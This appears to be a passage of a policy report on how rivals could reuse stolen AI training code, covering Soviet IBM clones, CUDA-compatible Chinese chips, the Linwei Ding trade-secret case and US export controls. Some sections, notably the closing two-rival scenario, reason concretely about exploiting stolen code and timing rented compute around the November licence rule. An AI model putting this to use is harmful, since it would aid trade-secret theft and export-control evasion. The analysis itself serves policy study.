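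|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1020 | Minsk | 1971 | 20 / 15–17 | 256 / 64 |
| ES-1030 | Yerevan | 1972 | 100 / 60–70 | 512 / 128 |
| ES-1040 | Karl-Marx-Stadt | 1973 | 380 / 250–300 | 1,024 / 256 |

The completion dates come from Przhijalkovskiy and the other figures from the CIA. The processors of the two smaller models eventually worked satisfactorily, but users complained of overheating and of frequent breakdowns in disk drives and other attached equipment. An American manufacturer that examined the ES-1040 reportedly found it highly reliable. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) puts the price of an ES-1030 at about $1.24 million at the official exchange rate, compared with roughly $250,000 for a similar IBM 360/40.

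In 1977 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was roughly ten years behind in the mid-1970s. Its 1980 study put the lag for the same period at about seven years, but predicted that the gap would widen and that Soviet users in the late 1980s would have machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. By 1980 IBM had moved on to System/370, and the Soviet Union and its allies followed with a second series. IBM was also moving parts of its operating systems into proprietary microprograms, which outsiders could not easily copy. The Soviet side tried and failed to get a general licence for the new software.

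### Did copying end Soviet originality?

Critics say the decision to copy System/360 destroyed an original school of computer design. Bodrova and Kalinov consider it the least promising of the available plans. They argue that domestic projects lost money and momentum while costly, bulky copies filled Soviet computer centres. In a later article, *How IBM Won* (2025), they conclude that the authorities ignored the other options that leading scientists had proposed.

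Keldysh's figures show that the gap already existed when the Soviets decided to copy IBM, so copying did not create it. Original work also continued. The BESM-6 remained in production into the late 1980s, and Lebedev's institute went on to design the Elbrus supercomputers. The CIA estimated that the new IBM-compatible family made up only 17 percent of the value of Soviet computer production in 1975, but some of the rest was also copied, including a minicomputer apparently modelled on a Hewlett-Packard machine. Shilov, in *The Development of Computing in the USSR in Comparison with the USA*, argues that people who speak of a Soviet "golden age" in computing exaggerate real achievements, whether they date its end to the IBM copies or to the collapse of the USSR.

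The critics' case is stronger for general-purpose data processing. The Minsk plant stopped making its own Minsk-32 by the end of 1975, and the CIA found no significant improvements in the Soviet versions of IBM's system software. Soviet programmers had learned to reproduce the software without fully understanding why IBM had structured it that way.

Defenders reply that the country had no other affordable way to get a large body of software. Levin says nobody in the USSR was seriously trying to write comparable system software, and Dorodnitsyn's assessment supports him. But the licences from ICL and Siemens were a real alternative. They were cheaper than IBM's and would have brought engineers who could answer questions. The government did not provide the foreign currency for them, which shows only that copying IBM was the option it was willing to pay for.

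Copying also saved less time than its supporters had hoped, since adapting the operating systems took as long as writing new ones would have. Its main advantage was lower risk, because the developers knew from the start that the design worked and that customers could use it. A domestic architecture would have depended on the same scarce circuits and poor disk drives, and would have needed its own operating systems.

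### Three levels of CUDA compatibility

Chip designers can try something similar with CUDA. How much they gain depends on the level at which their product matches Nvidia's.

| Level | What the chip's maker supplies | What a rival could reuse | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A compiler for CUDA source code | Ordinary kernels, after recompiling | Embedded PTX, and Nvidia's libraries, which come already compiled |
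| Library | Its own versions of libraries such as cuBLAS and NCCL | Code that reaches the chip through those libraries | The laboratory's own kernels |
| Binary | Hardware or a driver that accepts compiled CUDA programs | Compiled programs, without their source code | Instructions for which the chip has no counterpart |

A binary-compatible chip would be the closest equivalent to the Soviet machines. A thief who has the training code usually doesn't need one, because source compatibility is enough for the laboratory's own kernels and library compatibility is enough for most of the remaining code. Software translators such as SCALE and ZLUDA try to provide CUDA compatibility on chips that weren't designed for it.

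Moore Threads, MetaX and Hygon are the Chinese companies usually associated with this approach. There is much less public evidence about them than about Huawei's Ascend, and most of it concerns inference. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that Moore Threads, MetaX and Hygon all supported the model when DeepSeek released it in April. Moore Threads ran both versions of the model on its MTT S5000, using the FlagOS software package, and published ready-made installations. MetaX supported only the smaller version, V4-Flash. Hygon said that it had also optimised the model for its accelerators.

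The manufacturers made these claims without giving speeds or accuracy scores, and the claims are weak evidence of CUDA compatibility. Huawei, whose chips have an entirely different design, met the same deadline. So did Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, by adapting the public inference engine vLLM. If companies can support a new model at once by adapting widely used software, a launch-day announcement does not show how much CUDA code a chip can run unchanged.

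The announcements also leave open whether the chips can handle training. Moore Threads markets the S5000 for both training and inference, but that isn't evidence of a completed training run. The only training code that TrendForce mentions is Huawei's. A rival choosing among these chips would have to test them itself, starting with how many of the stolen kernels compile.

### Where the comparison with System/360 holds

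In both cases, a published interface lets engineers reproduce a machine's behaviour without copying its circuits, but small departures from that interface can stop software from working. The ES-1040 ran IBM's operating system, while the ES-1020, from the same official family, apparently did not run even one IBM program properly. Similarly, a chip that handles nearly all CUDA functions could fail on one that a training run needs.

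The maker of a compatible chip also has to keep following another company's designs. IBM added features in System/370 that the Soviet engineers then had to reproduce. Nvidia changes its chips more abruptly, as when it dropped Hopper's main matrix instruction in the next generation. Stolen code does not change, so a chip would only have to match the generation the code was written for. But any chip takes years to design, and the code and its methods would be out of date by the time the chip was ready.

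### Where it fails

System/360 is a poor comparison for CUDA-compatible chips because tuned GPU kernels depend on hardware details that the interface does not hide, such as how many circuits the chip has and how long each step takes. An accounting program on System/360 did not depend on these details. It gave the same answer on a slow machine as on a fast one, and the customer could usually wait.

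Suppose a chip accepts every CUDA instruction but has 100 processing units instead of the H100's 132, and 128 kilobytes of shared memory per unit instead of 228. DeepSeek's matrix kernel for one output size creates 128 tiles, which an H100 can process in one round. The new chip needs two rounds, and its units are idle 36 percent of the time. A kernel that keeps seven pairs of input slices in shared memory, at 32 kilobytes per pair, needs 224 kilobytes and does not start. The new chip has room for only four pairs, so an engineer has to change the kernel and test it again.

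A designer could avoid this by also matching the H100's number of processing units, the size of each of its memories, the shape of its matrix instructions, and the relative speed of its multiplications and exponentials. That would be closer to duplicating the chip than to building a compatible one, and it would require a factory able to make it. The Soviet designers did not have to copy IBM's hardware this closely and could use their own circuits, because the software did not depend on the difference.

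A CUDA-compatible chip may also produce different numerical results from Nvidia's. The ES machines shared System/360's data formats and instruction set, so programmers knew what each instruction should return. DeepSeek, by contrast, had to take measurements to discover that FP8 sums on Nvidia's Hopper chips were imprecise. A compatible chip that adds more precisely would do no harm, but one that adds less precisely could destabilize a training run that had been stable on Nvidia's hardware.

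An instruction set also covers only one machine, while a frontier training run uses thousands of chips. Even a chip that runs CUDA kernels perfectly needs links as fast as NVLink and network cards that work with code such as DeepEP. CUDA's kernel language does not cover these parts of the cluster, so a rival would have to match them separately or rewrite the communication code.

For a rival with stolen source code, a good CUDA-compatible chip would therefore be much like an Nvidia chip of another generation. Ordinary code would compile and its engineers could keep working in a familiar language, but they would still have to retune or replace the fastest kernels.

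## Stolen code used as a specification

A rival that lacks the hardware to run stolen training code can still read it and use it as a specification from which engineers write their own version. The code is more exact than a research paper, because a program must define every setting and the order of every operation, while a paper can leave them out. But code seldom explains the decisions in it, and some of those decisions make sense only on the original chip.

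### An extract with both kinds of content

Much of a training codebase is independent of the chip, including the model's structure, the optimiser's settings, the learning-rate schedule, the order of operations, the fixes for instability, and the tests with their expected outputs. Other parts record what engineers measured on one chip and may mislead engineers using another. The extract below is invented, but most of its lines resemble choices that DeepSeek has published.

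```python
optimiser = AdamW(lr=2e-4, betas=(0.9, 0.95), weight_decay=0.1)  # 1

def expert_layer(x):
    scores = sigmoid(router(x.float()))               # 2
    chosen = top_k(scores, k=8, max_nodes=4)          # 3
    share = scores[chosen] / scores[chosen].sum()     # 4
    y = run_experts(x, chosen, scale_tile=128,        # 5
                    flush_every=128, comm_sms=20)     # 6
    return (share * clamp(y, -10, 10)).sum()          # 7
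```

| Line | What it sets | What to do on a different chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The optimiser and its settings | Keep |
| 2 | Expert scores in FP32 | Keep, because small errors can send a token to another expert |
| 3 | Eight experts per token, on at most four nodes | Keep the eight; the limit of four suits one kind of network |
| 4 | Each chosen expert's share of the result | Keep, including the order of the two steps |
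| 5 | One FP8 scale factor for every 128 values | Keep with FP8, drop with BF16 |
| 6 | Moving partial sums to FP32 after 128 products; 20 processing units for communication | Discard and measure again |
| 7 | A limit on extreme values | Keep |

The number 128 appears twice for different reasons. In line 5, it helps preserve the model's precision on any chip that uses FP8. In line 6, it only compensates for the imprecise sums of Nvidia's Hopper chips. A reader who did not know Hopper could not tell from the code which 128 is specific to those chips.

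Engineers can sort many settings by asking whether a change would alter the result of the calculation. `comm_sms` affects only speed, so a rival can choose its own value. `flush_every` affects rounding. Changing the number of experts or the limit in line 7 produces a different model, and the rival would need experiments to find out how well it learns.

This test does not show why the laboratory chose a value. DeepSeek introduced the four-node limit because the H800 cluster had slow links between nodes, but the limit looks like a discovery about learning because it changes which experts a token can use. A rival with a uniformly fast network might keep it for years without any benefit. The rival could also delete a line that looks like old chip tuning but still has a purpose, as Anthropic's engineers did with the workaround in Claude's TPU code.

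Comments and version history would help with both problems. A thief who copied the whole repository could see which settings the engineers changed together, how they described the changes, and which ideas they tried and dropped. Knowing about the dropped ideas might save the most compute, since research papers seldom list them.

### Rebuilding from published work

DeepSeek's publications offer a lawful way to study the use of code as a specification. The company has released papers, final model weights, inference code and many kernels, but not its complete training code or data. Outsiders have less of the training recipe than a thief would get, but the code they have is cleaner and better documented than most internal code.

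The DAPO project of ByteDance and Tsinghua University shows how much a paper can leave unspecified. In early 2025, its researchers tried to repeat the reinforcement learning described in DeepSeek's R1 paper, starting from the same 32-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek had used in one experiment. Their first version scored 30 points on the AIME mathematics problems, compared with DeepSeek's 47. They suspected that the paper had omitted important details, and four changes of their own raised the score to 50.

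One of DAPO's four changes concerned how the loss averages over answers of different lengths. If every answer counts equally, a token in a 10,000-token answer has a hundredth of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. DAPO instead gave every token the same weight. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether the company had made the same change, but someone with the training code could check in a minute.

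DAPO's researchers worked on Nvidia chips, so their difficulties came entirely from missing information. *UCCL-EP* rewrites DeepEP, DeepSeek's expert-communication library, to work with AMD's GPUs and with network cards from several makers. Its developers had the full source code, and their difficulties came from the change of hardware. DeepEP relies on certain messages arriving in the order they were sent. Amazon's network cards do not guarantee this, so a direct port could read data before all of it had arrived. The developers had to recognise that assumption and then attach a small tag to each message, which the receiver uses to restore the order.

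The finished library was about as fast as DeepEP on an all-Nvidia cluster. On 16 AMD nodes, it raised the training speed of DeepSeek-V3 by up to 45 percent over AMD's own training framework.

| Team | Starting material | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, on Nvidia GPUs | The R1 paper | About 2 months after publication | 50 points on AIME, compared with DeepSeek's 47 |
| *UCCL-EP*, on AMD and Nvidia GPUs | DeepEP's source code | About 10 months after publication | Up to 45% faster training on AMD |
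| AMD, on its MI355X | V4-Pro's weights and model code | 26 days of tuning | More than 100 times the first version's throughput, for inference |
| Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, on Ascend 910C | V4-Pro's weights, paper and a public recipe | About 3 months after publication | 34.22% MFU in further training |

These calendar times are a poor measure of labour because the teams differed in size and did not all start on the day of publication. None of the four teams pretrained a large model from scratch. Still, the times suggest that competent engineers can turn a good description of one component or one stage of training into fast code for another chip within months.

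### Why reference outputs matter

Line 4 of the extract shows how easily a rewritten program can differ from the original. Suppose a layer has three experts with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the router chooses the two with the highest scores. The code divides the two chosen scores by their sum, 1.5, to get shares of 0.6 and 0.4. An engineer working from a written summary might divide by the sum of all three scores, 1.8, and get 0.5 and 0.33. If the two experts return 2 and 1, the original layer outputs 1.6 and the rewritten one outputs 1.33.

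Both versions run, and both would probably train, because the rest of the network can adapt to outputs that are 17 percent smaller. A falling loss would therefore not reveal the mistake, but the rival could find it immediately by running one stored input and comparing the result with the correct output. The mistake would do more damage if the rival had also stolen weights, since those weights were trained with the original shares.

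For training, a useful set of reference values includes the output of every layer, the gradients from the backward pass and the weights after one update. Even a single known answer can help, as it did when Huang checked his port of DeepSeek-V4-Flash to AMD's MI250. Reference values are most useful when they cover small pieces of the program, because an error in the final output could come from any piece.

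A rival whose chips cannot run the stolen code may still be able to use it to generate reference outputs. If the codebase includes plain versions of its kernels for testing, as Reflection's did, a miniature model can run on an ordinary processor. A training step on 4,096 tokens with 10 million active parameters takes about 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, which a processor doing 100 billion a second finishes in a few seconds. A miniature run checks the formulas, but it cannot show how the full model behaves after months of training, and it does not help with operations that exist only as kernels for the original chip.

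### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google from 2019 to 2023, took material closer to a specification than a working codebase. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's TPU and GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate and carry out tasks, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network card.

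Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors said Ding avoided Google's monitoring by pasting text and diagrams into the Notes app on his work laptop and exporting them from there. The case at trial centred on 105 documents that described systems, so he would have had to write most of the software again even if he had used identical chips.

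While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate it. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a November 2023 company document that cited experience with Google's ten-thousand-card platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". These were sales claims meant to raise money, and prosecutors accused Ding of lying to investors about his credentials.

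At the end of the trial, prosecutor Molly Priedeman told the jury that, in the view of the government's experts, the documents allowed Ding to "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that Google had spent more than ten years building (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). The defence answered that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. It also denied that they were trade secrets, because more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them and Google's patents had already made some of the information public.

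Another of Ding's lawyers, Lora Krsulich, had argued in her opening statement that the documents had little value on their own. She compared them to one piece of a complex puzzle and said the value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into its infrastructure.

The jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers wrote in a later motion, excerpted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), that the jury had found 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets unproven.

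On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the espionage convictions and upheld those for theft, Reuters reported. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, which economic espionage requires. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as seeing signs only that Ding began wanting to make money from the Chinese government in late 2023, months after the copying. The judge described the theft in his ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

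Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, 2026). On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, two years of supervised release, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

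### What Ding's company built

No public evidence shows that Zhisuan built a supercomputer, and accounts of its software differ. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that the company developed a software platform to help train AI models. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), which follows the State Department's statement, reports only that Ding promoted the company's ability to develop software that speeds up machine learning. Neither account covers how well any software worked or whether it used Google's documents. By the sentencing, Ding's lawyers described Zhisuan as defunct.

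It is also unclear how much money Zhisuan had. In October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three linked entities. It said MiraclePlus had provided seed capital in exchange for a stake, but MiraclePlus denies having invested.

Zhisuan's lack of a product is weak evidence that the documents were useless. The company was less than a year old when Google discovered Ding's outside work and dismissed him in December 2023, and prosecutors indicted him the following March. A small company without a large cluster would probably have built little in that time even with complete source code.

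The convictions do not measure the value of the documents either. Under US law, a trade secret must have economic value because others do not know it, so the jury evidently thought that some of the material met this standard. It did not have to decide how much of a supercomputer someone could build from it. Federal sentencing guidelines take the size of the loss into account, and the standard range in this case was only zero to six months, which suggests that the court did not find a large financial loss. But Google's loss does not show how much a rival could gain, and a capable buyer might have gained far more from the documents than Ding did.

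### How much a specification is worth

A case outside AI supports the prosecution's view that a specification gives most of the value. The Ninth Circuit's *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026) concerns people who took thousands of confidential documents from Comet, an electronics company. According to the court's opinion, they delivered complete designs and a development plan for a competitor's new product lines in nine days. The products still had to be manufactured and tested. The court ordered a new trial because of a problem with the jury instructions, so the dispute is not over.

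Training code similarly reduces design work, because a reader gets the learning rate, the number formats, the balance between experts and many other settings without repeating the experiments behind them. These settings carry over to a different chip better than any kernel does.

Other evidence suggests that a specification helps less with the work that follows design. The Soviet Union had IBM's manuals and software but saved little time on the operating systems. DeepSeek reportedly failed to train R2 on Ascend chips even with code it had written itself. It already knew the recipe, so a perfect specification would not have prevented that failure.

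Krsulich's puzzle argument therefore holds for someone like Ding, who had neither Google's hardware nor a large staff. It is much weaker for a company that already trains large models, because such a company has its own cluster, kernels and operators and may lack only a few of the laboratory's results. A ten-line fix for instability could prevent a failed training run, and the company's engineers could add it to their own code in an afternoon without running any of the stolen code.

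AI agents probably make a specification more valuable, because they reduce the work of turning it into new code. If an agent can write kernels for another chip in days, as Anthropic reported for AMD's MI355X, a rival's disadvantage lies more in not knowing what to write and not having tests to check it. An agent cannot recover information that the code never contained, such as the training data or the reason for a strange constant. It would have to find substitutes by running experiments on the rival's own chips.

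## Export controls and a rival's access to matching hardware

Dependence on particular chips hinders the reuse of stolen training code only if the rival cannot get those chips. For code written for Nvidia's chips, that depends heavily on US export controls. The strictest rules cover companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists as China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. Rivals in most of Europe could buy Nvidia's newest chips, so needing those chips would not stop them from reusing the code.

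### Which Nvidia chips Chinese firms could buy

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, says its rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. Nvidia responded to each round with a chip that stayed within the new limits.

| From | Best Nvidia training chip open to Chinese buyers | Compared with an H100 |
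|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | H800 | Same tensor cores, slower links |
| October 2023 | H20 | Same generation, about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed |
| April 2025 | None without a licence, until Washington agreed in July to license the H20 | – |
| January 2026 | H200, with a licence for each sale | Same arithmetic speed, more memory |

A chip can match stolen code and still be a poor choice for running it. The H20 runs CUDA code written for the H100, because both are Hopper chips, but its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is only about 148 trillion FLOPs per second. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's tuned port achieved 274 trillion useful FLOPs per second on each Ascend 910C.

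The H200 is a much better match for Hopper code. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions of sale. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. Washington also charged a 25 percent tariff on chips that passed through the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. A rival with H200s could therefore run stolen Hopper code unchanged, but not the fastest kernels written for Blackwell.

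### What reached China by late 2026

In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries of the licensed chips as negligible, even though more buyers had licences. The first H200s arrived in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company was reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

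By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to import them, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Both numbers come from unnamed sources. Nvidia itself reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The company then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

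The stockpile is much larger than that quarter's sales could have supplied. An eight-chip H200 server cost roughly $300,000 on China's unofficial market in late 2025, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, and 600,000 chips would cost more than $22 billion.

Even one of the smaller deliveries gives a company enough matching hardware to use stolen code in a large training run, as long as it can spare the chips from other work. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which 10,000 H200s could complete in about 32 days at 35 percent utilisation.

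Since January, Beijing has done more than Washington to keep H200s out of the mainland. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that China had largely refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. Chinese officials want companies to depend less on American technology. The Information reported in July that officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training, and wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference. Pretraining with stolen code is a form of training, so it would be a use that Beijing was prepared to allow.

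### Smuggled chips and what model weights reveal

Some chips reach China without permission. CNA reports, without giving a number, that intermediaries have shipped small quantities of H200s by indirect routes. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. At the H200 server price, 4,000 H200s would cost about $450 million, so only a state or a very rich company could afford to smuggle that many.

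Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a forensic study of published model weights, provides better evidence of access to Blackwell. Training starts from random weights, which a GPU generates by dividing the work among its processing units. The same seed therefore gives a different pattern on a Hopper chip with 132 units than on a Blackwell chip with 148 or 152. Traces of the starting pattern survive training, so the researchers could search for a combination of seed and chip layout that reproduced it.

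Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, including both DeepSeek-V4 models, matched Blackwell. The weakest of the six main results was 49 standard deviations above random variation, while chance alone should produce a best match of about eight standard deviations in a search of that size. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

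The study shows which chips generated the starting weights, so the same chips probably, but not certainly, did the training. It does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. If they did the training, each run used about 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips by Unemployment Labs' estimate, with a full range of 200 to 8,000. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper.

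### Renting chips abroad

The four companies could have used Blackwell without importing any chips. For several years, Chinese companies rented time on advanced chips in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were going into data centres in Malaysia for ByteDance's use.

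Since 19 November 2026, a new rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows the centre gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts offering such access. Centres that already offered it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

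National Law Review puts the limit at 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 B200s. Most large training runs would exceed it, but a rival could still do useful work below it. At 35 percent utilisation, 757 H200s could complete the pretraining computation for DeepSeek-V3 in about five months and for V4-Pro in 14. A rival could not easily avoid the limit by splitting a run among several sites, because the rule counts data centres together if their networks let them share work.

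The rule also does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* cites a recent deal between Tencent and the American company Oracle as a sign that such rentals remained possible. The bureau also claims that a 2023 rule already restricted exports to foreign data centres whose main user is a company headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

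### How controls affect the cost of porting

A rival that cannot get Nvidia chips has to port stolen CUDA code to other chips. Controls on chip manufacturing make this harder by limiting the supply of those chips. Huawei cannot make enough Ascend chips for its home market, and the November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips manufactured abroad.

Over several years, the same controls may make porting easier. Companies that cannot rely on getting Nvidia chips have a reason to fund kernels, compilers and communication libraries for other chips, and their engineers gain experience in moving code. The clearest example is iFlytek, which the US government blacklisted in 2019. Much of this work is public, including DeepSeek's Ascend libraries, so a thief can use it too.

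It is hard to say how much of this work the controls caused. Beijing's pressure to use domestic chips would push Chinese companies in the same direction even if Washington allowed all chip exports. Companies outside China, such as Apple, Google and Anthropic, have also made code easier to move between chips for commercial reasons. Porting would have become easier without the controls, though probably more slowly for Ascend.

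Most leading Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips for pretraining, despite the export controls and pressure from Beijing. DeepSeek appears to have started training V4 on Blackwell chips while it was preparing its Ascend software. It plans to train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*.

If sales resumed, a rival with new H200s could run stolen Hopper code immediately, and Chinese companies would have less commercial reason to pay for ports. But existing tools and skills would remain. Even Nvidia's weaker products help keep developers on CUDA. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules.

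### Positions on chips and code

Supporters of stricter controls want to limit the computing power itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the November rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Members of Congress from both parties have expressed concern about China's access to Nvidia's chips. WilmerHale infers that the administration was divided, because the bureau stressed in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and ordered its release.

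The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists "algorithmic theft", along with cyber-espionage and weapons development, among the things a hostile country could do with advanced AI. On this argument, fewer chips would mean less theft. One can also infer from the code's dependence on hardware that fewer chips would make stolen code less useful, but this is not among the rule's stated aims.

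Supporters of chip sales to China want American companies to keep that market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for H200 exports, arguing that excluding American chipmakers could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees export controls, said that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". If the sales keep Chinese engineers writing for CUDA, those engineers will develop fewer tools for porting code, but the chips they buy can also run stolen CUDA code. The strategy also depends on Beijing allowing the imports.

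A third approach is to protect code and algorithms directly. The Justice Department's prosecution of Linwei Ding and the State Department's sanctions on his company punish theft whether or not the thief has suitable chips. This approach covers rivals in every country, including those that can buy any chip. It also does not depend on export policy, which has changed direction several times since 2022. The November rule, for example, removed a classification for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 as part of a wider rule the government never enforced. Relying on security alone is risky because a successful thief keeps the code, and a lack of matching chips may then be the only remaining obstacle.

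Chinese companies and officials object to the new limits. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", and the Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures.

### Two rivals with the same stolen code

Suppose two Chinese companies hold the same stolen code, written for Hopper chips, and want to pretrain a model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One rents 4,000 H200s abroad, while the other owns 4,000 Ascend 910Cs and has no Nvidia chips. The table assumes that each H200 does as much useful work as an H800 did in V3's training, and that the Ascend chips reach the speeds the Shenzhen institute measured before and after tuning.

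| | H200 | Ascend 910C, public recipe | Ascend 910C, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful speed per chip (trillion FLOPs/s) | 432 | 93 | 274 |
| Days of training on 4,000 chips | 65 | 302 | 102 |
| Chips needed to finish in 65 days | 4,000 | 18,600 | 6,300 |

These times exclude breakdowns and the efficiency lost on larger clusters, and the three speeds come from different models. The times still suggest that a chip shortage would not stop a large company with a good port of the code. The 6,300 tuned 910Cs would fill only about 17 of the more than 300 CloudMatrix384 systems that Huawei has deployed.

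The companies differ more in the work they must do before training starts. The one with H200s has to replace the laboratory's internal services and adapt the code to the provider's storage and network, but it can keep the kernels, the FP8 recipe and most of the communication code. An experienced team might need weeks. The company with Ascend chips has to replace the fastest kernels, train in BF16, write new expert communication and find the errors that the port introduces. That work took the Shenzhen institute about three months for further training alone, and DeepSeek reportedly never completed a successful run for R2.

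The company with H200s is more exposed to the law and to its provider. Its 4,000 chips are more than five times the November limit. Its provider would need a licence and have to investigate who owns its customers, and could end the contract during the run. But if the provider already served Chinese customers and the code was ready on the day the rule took effect, a 65-day run would finish on 23 January, more than three weeks before the provider's deadline for a licence.

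No provider can withdraw the other company's Ascend chips, and that company can reuse its port for the next model or the next stolen codebase. It can also check the port without breaking the rule by renting a single server with eight H200s, which uses about 1 percent of the permitted computing power. That server would be enough for a layer-by-layer comparison like Ant Group's on a small version of the model.

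If the first company loses its rented chips after one run, it will have a trained model but no port, and will be months behind the second company. It could reduce that risk by starting a port during the rental, while it still has Nvidia chips to check the results against.
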